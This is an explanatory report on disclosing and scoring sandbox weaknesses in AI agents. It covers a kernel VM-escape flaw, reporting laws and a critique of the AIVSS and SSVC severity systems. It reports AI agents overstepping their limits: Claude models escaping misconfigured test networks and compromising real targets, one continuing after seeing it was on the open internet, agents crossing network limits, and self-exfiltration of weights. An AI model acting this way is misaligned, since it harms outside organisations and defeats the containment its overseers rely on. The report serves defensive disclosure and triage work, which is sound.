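The best argument for telling customers about a weakness before it is patched is that they can protect themselves in the meantime. If they know that the list of approved hosts is weaker than it looks, they can shorten it, remove secrets from the sandbox, or stop running unattended agents on sensitive code.

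The argument against publishing a containment weakness is that the details help attackers and may help the agent itself. An agent that can search the web could read a description of the hole in its own sandbox while looking for a way to finish a task, and the next generation of models may be trained on that description. This is a reason to publish in stages. An early notice can identify the product, the kind of data at risk and the protective steps, and the finder can hold back the working method until a fix exists or the developer has clearly stopped working on one.

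### A flaw that belongs to everyone

Vercel's August bounty challenge turned up a flaw that let code in a virtual machine read the memory of the physical computer underneath. Yibelo, in *PwnEscape*, describes finding it within three days of taking up the challenge. Many other companies shared the flaw because it was in the Linux kernel's networking code.

The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that the researcher leaked host memory on Vercel's live service, but crashed a host and took full control of one only in a lab, on his own machines. A crash on the live service would have taken down every customer's sandbox on that host. Vercel said that no report in the challenge showed anyone reading a customer's files or secrets. Vercel had required a live demonstration for any payout, which is risky on shared computers, and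 the researcher was right to test the more destructive effects elsewhere.

The flaw became public in steps:

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 18 | Vercel opened the challenge |
| October 3 | Vercel's chief executive confirmed a "KVM 0day" on social media |
| October 14 | Linux developers merged a fix |
| October 15 | The researcher published an account of the flaw |
| October 16 | AlmaLinux, a version of Linux for servers, released patched kernels for testing |

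KVM is the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) noted on October 5 that Vercel had released no CVE, affected versions or patch details. So for 11 days, anyone who ran untrusted code on Linux virtual machines knew that a serious flaw existed but couldn't tell whether it affected them. The announcement also named the wrong component, since the flaw was in the networking code and not in KVM. Vercel would have done better to wait for the fix, or to say which systems were exposed and what their owners could do.

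Vercel handled private disclosure much better. According to Yibelo, it identified other affected providers, notified them and helped coordinate the fixes. Someone in Vercel's position should first tell the people who can write the fix, in this case the kernel's developers, and then the companies that have to install it. Private notices inevitably miss some of these companies. A small firm that runs agents on its own servers is unlikely to be on anyone's notification list, so it depends on the public advisory.

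*PwnEscape* (Blanco, 2026) reports different severity ratings for the flaw in that advisory: the kernel's maintainers scored it 9.3, Red Hat scored it 8.8, and Ubuntu listed it as Medium. Red Hat and Ubuntu supply their own versions of Linux, so their ratings may reflect differences between those products. But a company that installs only Critical fixes immediately would do so under the maintainers' rating and might wait weeks under Ubuntu's.

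The fix is also deliberately partial. Its author called it "a defence in depth measure", but that description of the patch doesn't indicate how serious the flaw was. Blanco noted a week after publication that the researchers were still withholding the complete method for taking over a host. That was sensible, because the fix was partial and many hosts were still unpatched.

### Weaknesses in a test environment

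A developer's internal test environment has no customers to warn, and a flaw in it normally gets no CVE because nobody else runs the same system. But agents in such environments have attacked outside organizations, most seriously when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

After OpenAI disclosed that incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its past test runs. InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic found three incidents across six runs. Claude models had reached the public internet through misconfigured networks and compromised real targets during hacking exercises. The environments came from Irregular, an outside company that runs such tests.

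Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate doesn't measure how Claude behaves when it can reach the internet, because most of the runs presumably had no open route to it.

Anthropic explains that Claude believed everything it could reach was part of the exercise and used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. In some cases an older model continued after seeing evidence that it was on the open internet, while the latest model stopped once it recognized this. The network mistake and the older model's persistence need separate fixes, so any report of the incidents should include both.

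The AI developer should first notify the organizations that the agents attacked. They may have exposed passwords or altered systems, and they won't be able to tell from their logs that the intruder came from a test. The developer should then notify the company that supplied the environment and that company's other clients, who may have the same misconfiguration. If the agents used an unknown flaw in third-party software, the developer should report it privately to the software's maker, as with any other vulnerability.

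There is a good case for telling the public too. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to carry out its own review, which found three incidents it had missed. A developer can describe how the containment failed without publishing its test tasks, which it may want to keep secret so that future models can't learn the answers.

### What the law requires

Four sets of rules are most directly relevant to these reports. They differ in what triggers a report and in whether the agent can trigger one.

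| Rules | Who must report | Trigger | Time limit | Does an agent's own use of a flaw count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | An actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident | 24 hours for a first warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | Possibly as an incident; doubtful as exploitation |
| EU general-purpose AI code | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | A serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days for such a breach; 2 to 15 days for other harms | Yes, if the breach is serious |
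| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Only with injury, catastrophic harm or certain kinds of deception |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | A safety incident | 72 hours | Probably much the same as in California |

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on September 11, 2026, and cover products already on the market. Makers report through a single EU platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must also inform affected users.

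Under the act, a vulnerability is actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that "a malicious actor" has used it in a system without the owner's permission. If planted text makes an agent send out source code, the person who planted it counts as the malicious actor. If the agent crosses a containment limit to fetch a missing package, it is unclear whether the definition applies, because it doesn't specify whether software can be a malicious actor. Most lawyers would probably hesitate to call the agent malicious.

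The other trigger, a severe incident, is easier to apply. An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, a product's ability to protect sensitive data or important functions, even if nobody acted maliciously. An agent that sends private code to an unlisted host could meet this definition. A developer should therefore check both definitions before concluding that it has nothing to report. The act is harder to apply to a test environment that nobody sells, because it covers products on the market.

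The EU's general-purpose AI code is voluntary, but developers use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. It lists "(self-)exfiltration" of model weights, the files that make up a trained model, among serious cybersecurity breaches. This covers a model that copies its own weights out as well as a thief who steals them. The code doesn't say how much harm makes a smaller breach serious, such as an agent leaking one customer's source code. It is also unclear whether the code applies to an unreleased research model, because the AI Act's duties are tied to models on the EU market.

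California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, sets a much higher threshold for reporting. Developers must report loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. They must report a model that deceives them to get around controls or monitoring only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behavior. Anthropic's three incidents probably required no report, since nobody was hurt and Claude thought it was doing the exercise. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and those summaries may be a better place to disclose a weakness in a test environment.

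New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 listed a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and critical failures of technical controls, if either showed an increased risk of critical harm. Those categories would have suited containment weaknesses well. Later amendments brought the act's wording much closer to California's, but with a shorter deadline.

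These deadlines generally start when the developer learns of the event, so a developer that never looks may never have anything to report. Anthropic learned of its three incidents only by reviewing old runs. None of the four sets of rules clearly requires a developer to search its logs after someone reports a sandbox weakness, although that search is the obvious way to find out whether an agent has already exploited it.

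A finder's report of an unexploited flaw, such as the first version of the allowlist report, triggers none of these duties on its own. From December 11, 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will also require makers to publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed, including the affected products and the severity. They may delay this, where justified, until users have had a chance to update. A developer that quietly fixed a flaw like Claude Code's second one would then have to tell its EU users about it, even if its own staff had found it first.

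## Would severity criteria written for agents do better?

Most developers that publish severity ratings under the Cyber Resilience Act will probably use CVSS, which is poorly suited to cases where the product itself is the attacker. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) examined whether CVSS and similar systems suit attacks on language models. Several groups have since proposed their own criteria, and the most detailed for agents is the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS).

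AIVSS comes from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 on March 19 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company co-published it, and the review board includes security staff from Anthropic and NIST. Despite this backing, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Vercel all rank reports in other ways in their published rules.

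### How AIVSS works

OWASP argues that the same flaw is more dangerous in a more capable system. In its example, a database flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0 exposes data in a passive reporting tool, but might lead an autonomous agent to read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor. AIVSS therefore starts with the flaw's CVSS base score, which must be from version 4.0 rather than 3.1, and adds points for what the agent can do.

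The scorer rates ten factors at 0, 0.5 or 1:

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is always in the loop | Acts alone only in non-critical or sandboxed work | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | Read-only tools or none | Can read and write, within a tight scope or allowlist | Broad, powerful tools |
| Language | Takes only structured inputs | Uses natural language to find information, not to act | Prompts directly drive planning and tools |
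| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals | Broad signals drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Limited variation, strict guardrails | High variation, weak guardrails |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs or "black box" reasoning | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Memory across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited changes, such as one per tool | Takes on roles as it runs |
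| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Complex coordination among agents |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools, or generate or run code |

The rest takes three steps:

- Gap = 10 − CVSS base score
- Uplift = gap × (sum of the factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS score = (CVSS base score + uplift) × mitigation factor, rounded to the nearest tenth

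OWASP calls the uplift the Agentic AI Risk Score. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The default is 0.97 because an attack on an agent may need only ordinary language, and other agents can turn a description of a flaw into an exploit.

The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or missing protections, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. It stays at 1.00 unless the scorer can show that the protections work.

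### Two agents with the same hole

Suppose two developers receive the allowlist report. One sells an agent that acts unattended only inside its sandbox, keeps no memory between sessions and always uses the same account. The other sells an agent that handles incoming bug reports unattended, deploys its own fixes, keeps a long-term memory and works with many other agents. In both products, sandboxed code can contact any host.

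The CVSS 4.0 base score is 7.1 (High) when the attacker is the agent, working over the network with low privileges, and the only damage is a high loss of confidentiality. The score is the same when the attacker is an outsider whose planted text reaches the agent during a user's ordinary work. Under version 3.1, the score depended on which of the two was treated as the attacker, so moving to version 4.0 resolves that disagreement even without AIVSS's additions.

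One reasonable set of factor ratings is:

| Factor | Limited agent | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.5 | 1 |
| Tools | 0.5 | 1 |
| Language | 1 | 1 |
| Context | 0.5 | 1 |
| Non-determinism | 0.5 | 1 |
| Opacity | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | 0.5 | 1 |
| Identity | 0 | 0.5 |
| Multi-agent | 0 | 1 |
| Self-modification | 1 | 1 |
| **Sum** | **5** | **9** |

Both agents get a full point for self-modification because the rubric gives one to any agent that can generate or run code, which includes every coding agent. But OWASP is inconsistent, since in one of its worked examples an agent with broad access to tools that write and run code gets only 0.5.

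The finder's script is a working exploit, so the threat multiplier is 0.97. The gap is 10 − 7.1 = 2.9 for both agents. The limited agent's uplift is 2.9 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 1.41, which brings its score to 8.5. The autonomous agent's uplift is 2.9 × 0.9 × 0.97 = 2.53, which brings its score to 9.6.

Those scores assume no effective mitigation. The mitigation factor changes them a great deal:

| Mitigation | Limited agent | Autonomous agent |
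|---|---|---|
| Weak or none | 8.5 (High) | 9.6 (Critical) |
| Partial | 7.1 (High) | 8.0 (High) |
| Strong | 5.7 (Medium) | 6.5 (Medium) |

OWASP describes the CVSS score as the "baseline risk floor", but the mitigation factor multiplies the total, so the final score can fall below the CVSS score. A flaw with strong mitigation can score no more than 6.7, which is Medium, even if it lets an attacker take over everything. With partial mitigation, the maximum is 8.3, so no flaw can be rated Critical.

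This gives the developer an easy way to lower a rating. The developer could cite the model's resistance to planted text as a mitigation, though not the broken filter itself. A model that usually refuses doesn't qualify as strong mitigation, which has to be validated and consistently enforceable. It might still qualify as partial mitigation, which covers protections that aren't reliably enforceable. The developer would then take 17% off the score of a sandbox weakness because the model usually refuses to follow planted text.

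The factors also lower the score for limits that may have failed. The limited agent gets half a point for tools because an allowlist restricts them, and half a point for autonomy because it acts alone only in a sandbox. The report shows that the allowlist doesn't work. Raising both factors to 1 brings the score to 8.8, so the mistake affects the score less in this case than the choice of mitigation factor does.

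AIVSS doesn't specify the attacker either, so the scorer has to choose one to get the CVSS score. Among OWASP's worked examples, the closest to an agent acting alone is an agent that keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session and uses them. Even there, OWASP bases the CVSS vector on an attacker with an ordinary user account. OWASP treats "rogue agents" as a condition that emerges when access control, traceability and goal enforcement fail, and gives them no category of their own.

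### Does the score describe the agent or the flaw?

Nine of the ten rubric entries could be filled in before anyone had found a flaw, and the tenth, opacity, depends only on the agent's logs and reasoning. If a team rates the agent once and uses the same factors for every report, the formula for an unmitigated flaw with a known exploit simplifies to:

AIVSS score = CVSS base score × (1 − 0.097 × factor sum) + 0.97 × factor sum

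For the autonomous agent, the AIVSS score is 0.127 × the CVSS score + 8.73. A five-point difference in CVSS therefore shrinks to about 0.6 points in AIVSS for the autonomous agent, and to about 2.6 for the limited agent.

| CVSS 4.0 score of the flaw | Limited agent | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (Low) | 5.9 (Medium) | 9.0 (Critical) |
| 5.3 (Medium) | 7.6 (High) | 9.4 (Critical) |
| 7.1 (High) | 8.5 (High) | 9.6 (Critical) |
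| 9.4 (Critical) | 9.7 (Critical) | 9.9 (Critical) |

AIVSS rates every unmitigated flaw in the autonomous agent as Critical if its CVSS score is 1.8 or more. OWASP tells users to treat scores within one severity band as equivalent, so a team that followed this advice couldn't tell a trivial flaw from a disastrous one. Sorting by the exact scores instead would give the same order as CVSS, because AIVSS applies the same factors to every flaw in the agent. AIVSS therefore wouldn't improve the ranking for a developer with one agent and a long queue of reports, and its severity bands would hide most of the differences between flaws.

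The equation also has no exception for flaws that do no damage. If a team gave the allowlist hole a CVSS score of 0.0, arguing that the user already holds the privileges, the autonomous agent would still score 8.7.

On another reading of the factors, two flaws in the same agent can score differently. OWASP calls the uplift a "Vulnerability-Specific Score", and its examples often give a factor 0 because it isn't relevant to the scenario. For instance, natural language gets 0 in a supply-chain attack, even though people presumably still talk to the agent.

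For the allowlist hole in the autonomous agent, a scorer might count only autonomy, tools, language and the ability to run code as relevant. This lowers the factor sum from 9 to 4 and the score from 9.6 to 8.2, below the limited agent's 8.5, which counts everything that agent can do. Rating the flaw rather than the agent makes the method more useful for triage, but the rubric covers only what the agent can do and has no test of relevance, so scorers would have to invent one.

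The first Claude Code network flaw had a score of 1.8 in its public record, although the sandbox blocked no traffic for the affected users. If that was a CVSS 4.0 score, AIVSS would raise it to 5.8 for the limited agent and 9.0 for the autonomous one. Those ratings look closer to the real danger. But a harmless display error with the same CVSS score would get the same increase, so AIVSS would correct the network flaw's score only by chance.

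OWASP advises that when the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, teams should restrict the agent rather than concentrate on patching the flaw. This is sensible when, for example, someone slowly manipulates an assistant's goals through conversation. It is bad advice for a hole in a sandbox, because patching the hole restores the restriction.

### How the formula changed

Version 0.5 used a different equation, which averaged the CVSS score and the sum of the factors, then multiplied the result by the threat multiplier, with no mitigation factor. Its list of factors included goal-driven planning where version 0.8 has natural language. With the same factor sums, the allowlist hole would have scored 5.9 for the limited agent and 7.8 for the autonomous one, compared with 8.5 and 9.6 under version 0.8.

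Averaging could greatly lower a severe flaw's score. In one scenario, an attacker adds malicious code to a library and takes over the computer of anyone who starts an agent that uses it. CVSS rates this 9.3. In version 0.5, OWASP gave it a factor sum of only 1.0, for a final score of 5.0, and said this "correctly moderates" the CVSS score. Later, the same document gives the category 5.5. In version 0.8, the scenario scores 9.7.

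Most of that increase comes from the new equation, which gives 9.4 even with the old factor sum of 1.0. The rest comes from the revised factors, which now add up to 6.5. Version 0.8 is clearly better here, since a full takeover of a computer is just as serious when the victim's agent is simple.

The new equation has the opposite problem, because it rates almost everything as severe. By CVSS score alone, three of OWASP's ten examples are Critical, three are High, three are Medium and one is Low. After the uplift, seven are Critical and three are High. Under version 0.5, four were High, five were Medium and one was Low.

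In version 0.5, OWASP said it had "adjusted" the factor values "to align with the specified risk ranking", so the ranking can't serve as evidence that the equation works.

OWASP later surveyed its contributors, in December 2025, and called the result an external validation signal, although contributors to a project aren't external to it. The contributors ranked access control violations first, closely followed by unsafe interaction with critical systems and manipulation of an agent's goals. In the worked examples of version 0.8, these score 9.7, 9.2 and 7.1, and goal manipulation has the lowest score of the ten examples. The ranking doesn't match the scores very well, though the comparison is a little unfair because the goal-manipulation example is a mild one.

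#### Arithmetic on ratings

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal. They rank findings by severity, but the difference between 5.0 and 6.0 doesn't represent the same increase in harm as the difference between 9.0 and 10.0. Users therefore shouldn't average scores across findings or read much into decimals. But a difference that crosses a band boundary, such as 6.8 to 7.2, is supposed to remain meaningful.

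This is good advice about the output, but the same objection applies to the inputs. The equation adds ten ordinal ratings as if half a point of memory equaled half a point of autonomy, then multiplies the sum by a gap in CVSS, which is also built from ordered categories. It is hard to see why the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 should matter if the difference between 9.4 and 9.7 doesn't. Spring and colleagues made much the same complaint about CVSS, though its scores at least later turned out to track its maintainers' judgments.

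Little evidence supports the weights so far. All ten factors count equally, though the survey suggests that the contributors consider some risks more serious than others. OWASP says the 0.67 value for strong mitigation is provisional and came from design consensus, and plans to adjust it as organizations report results.

### Do scorers agree with each other?

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) tested whether people using AIVSS version 0.5 reached the same ratings in *Beyond the Mandate*. The researchers had already used it to score 48 threats to the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's system for letting agents buy things on a user's behalf. Eight people from universities and industry then rated a sample of 25 threats. Each person filled in the CVSS metrics and the ten factors for 15 of them, and the researchers calculated the scores.

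Agreement was high. The raters' severity bands matched the original ones in 111 of 120 ratings (92.5%), and pairs of raters agreed 92.3% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.80. Because there were so few threats, though, its 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.52 to 0.98.

Aviv and colleagues gave every rater a fixed deployment and a described attack, so nobody had to decide who the attacker was, a decision that causes much of the disagreement over the allowlist report. Only eight of the 48 threats reached High in any deployment, so many ratings probably fell in the same band anyway. They reported agreement on the final bands, which can hide disagreement about the metrics and factors that produced them.

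The equation itself also makes agreement easier because it reduces the effect of disagreements about CVSS. In version 0.5, the average cuts any such disagreement in half. In version 0.8, if two people give the autonomous agent's flaw CVSS 4.0 scores of 5.5 and 7.7, they get AIVSS scores of 9.4 and 9.7, both Critical.

The study also shows that rating the flaw can work in practice. Aviv and colleagues counted non-determinism only when a model's decision helped the attack succeed, and self-modification only when the agent could change its own code, prompt, tools or policy. They scored each threat separately for each deployment. Reusing a payment authorization scored 6.3 with a single shopping agent and 6.7 where several agents could use the same authorization at once. The researchers had to add these rules themselves to make the factors more specific.

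Version 0.8's mitigation factor may be the hardest part to apply consistently, and a related study suggests why. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They chose the same level for 60% of the controls and were within one level for 96.7%. They disagreed most when documentation described a control but there was no inspectable evidence that the system enforced it.

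In AIVSS, a difference of one level can change the severity band. For the autonomous agent, the allowlist hole falls from Critical to High to Medium as the mitigation rating rises from weak to partial to strong. The 60% comes from a different scale, so it may not match how often AIVSS users would disagree, but the same dispute seems likely whenever a developer cites a protection that the finder can't inspect.

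These studies measured consistency. Neither shows that attackers are more likely to exploit flaws with higher AIVSS scores, or that customers lose more when they do.

### SSVC: choosing an action

CERT/CC and CISA use Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which replaces the arithmetic with a decision tree. A team answers a few questions and follows the branches to an action. Different users get different trees, because a company installing a fix faces a different decision from the company writing it.

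CISA's tree asks four questions:

- Is anyone exploiting the flaw, or is there a public proof of concept?
- Could an attacker reliably automate the attack, from finding targets to exploiting them?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control of the affected system, or of its information?
- How much would exploitation harm the organization's essential work or the public's well-being: low, medium or high?

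The tree has four outcomes. "Track" means fixing the flaw within the normal update schedule. "Track*" has the same schedule but calls for closer monitoring. "Attend" means involving supervisors and fixing the flaw sooner than usual, and "Act" means involving senior leaders and fixing it as soon as possible.

For the allowlist report, suppose the limited agent does work of medium importance to its customer, while the autonomous agent helps run an essential service. The finder has reported privately, so there is no public exploit. The attack is automatable because the same planted text could work on many agents. A team could call the impact partial because the attacker gets the code in the sandbox but does not control the customer's computer.

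| Situation | Limited agent | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|
| The report is private and nobody has used the hole | Track | Attend |
| The finder has published the script | Track | Attend |
| The team counts an agent's own use of the hole as active exploitation | Attend | Act |

Someone could argue that the impact is total, because the attacker can take everything in the sandbox. That wouldn't change either result in the first row. In the other rows, it would move the limited agent from Track to Track* and from Attend to Act, but the autonomous agent's results would stay the same. SSVC therefore limits the effect of some arguments that could change a CVSS band.

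The last row is difficult because SSVC reserves active exploitation for evidence of real attackers using a flaw. An agent that crosses its network limit to fetch a missing package may not qualify as an attacker, much as it may not count as a "malicious actor" under the Cyber Resilience Act. A team that takes the definition literally could leave the flaw at Track even after seeing agents use it on their own. Adding such use to the definition would be easy, and the tree would then produce a sensible result without new weights or equations.

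SSVC has no criterion for how autonomous an agent is. The two agents get different results only because their work differs in importance. If both helped run the same essential service, they would get the same result, even though people would have less chance to notice a problem with the unattended agent. The importance of the work also depends on the customer, and a developer with thousands of customers can't know how important it is to each one. CERT/CC's tree for software suppliers works better here because it uses public safety as a criterion instead of one organization's work. Its outcomes range from Defer to Immediate and describe when to develop the fix.

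SSVC has more official backing than AIVSS. CISA uses it and publishes answers to its first three questions for many CVEs. CERT/CC tested whether a small group of analysts using an early draft agreed with each other, but the result is weak evidence of how people would apply today's questions to agents.

There is also some evidence that SSVC gives quite different priorities from other systems. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared several ways of scoring the same vulnerabilities, including SSVC, and found almost no agreement beyond chance. Even SSVC results agreed only weakly with each other when the importance of the affected organization's work changed, though SSVC is supposed to respond to that change. A team using two systems should expect them to conflict often, but the conflicts don't show which system is wrong, since they measure different things.

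The AIVSS version 0.8 equation does not use SSVC. OWASP is working with industry and academic partners on a decision tree for agents, which it wants teams to use alongside AIVSS to turn severity bands into actions. If the tree starts from those bands, almost every unmitigated flaw in a highly autonomous agent will enter it as Critical. A tree with questions about the flaw itself would avoid this.

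### Proposals that change less

Some proposals would not change the severity scale. One is to handle security and safety findings separately, as OpenAI does with its two bounty programs. OpenAI gave no figures in its announcement on how consistently its triagers sort reports.

Other people want AI flaws to have their own identifiers, such as the proposed AVE. The AI Vulnerability Database, a volunteer-led project, already catalogs AI failures under its own numbers. Such identifiers could be useful for a behavior that appears in several models and doesn't come from a defect in conventional code. The allowlist hole doesn't need one because it already fits the CVE definition, and a second identifier could make the hole harder for a customer's scanner to find. An identifier only names a flaw, so it can't help a team decide how serious the flaw is.

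*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard report for AI flaws and calls for legal protection for outside researchers and a shared system that would pass a report to every developer it might affect. Such a system would have suited the Docker flaw, which Cursor, OpenAI and Google judged separately and in three different ways. The developers might still have disagreed, but each would have seen the same evidence. The paper argues for the system but doesn't test it.

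*Graph of Effort* (2025) supplements CVSS. It estimates how much effort an attacker would need to use AI at each step of an attack, and the result can inform CVSS 4.0's optional Automatable metric. That metric doesn't affect the score, so the rating stays comparable with other CVSS ratings. The method rates the whole flaw by its easiest step, which seems wrong for most attacks because an attacker has to complete every step. It makes somewhat more sense for a containment weakness, because the agent is already running code inside the sandbox, and finding and exploiting the weakness may be the only step left.

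*CORTEX* (2025) criticizes CVSS for having no AI-specific modifiers and proposes a composite risk score for AI systems in general. A company could use such a score to decide which of its systems needs the most attention. But a triage team would have the same problem as with AIVSS, because a score for the whole system can't distinguish between two flaws in it.

### The price of a second number

AIVSS gives the developer and the finder much more to argue about. CVSS 4.0 has 11 base metrics, and AIVSS adds ten factors, a threat multiplier and a mitigation factor, for a total of 23 choices. The finder often can't check the added ones, because only the developer knows how complete the agent's logs are or how well its other protections performed in testing. Stenberg objected that CVSS's single number hides too much context. AIVSS has the same problem, because its longer calculation also ends in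 a single number.

The best case for AIVSS is that it helps a customer with many agents decide which ones to restrict first. Autonomy, tools and memory matter when comparing a read-only assistant with an agent that can deploy code, and the ten factors are a reasonable checklist for that. But a developer's triage team usually has one agent and many reports, and needs to decide which flaw to fix first.

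AIVSS also uses the same 0-to-10 scale and severity bands as CVSS, so people will compare the scores even though OWASP warns that they aren't directly comparable. In the autonomous agent, the allowlist hole scores 9.6 under AIVSS, while Broadcom gave a CVSS score of 9.3 to a flaw that let code in a virtual machine take over its host. A customer who installs fixes in order of score would stop the source code leak before protecting the host.
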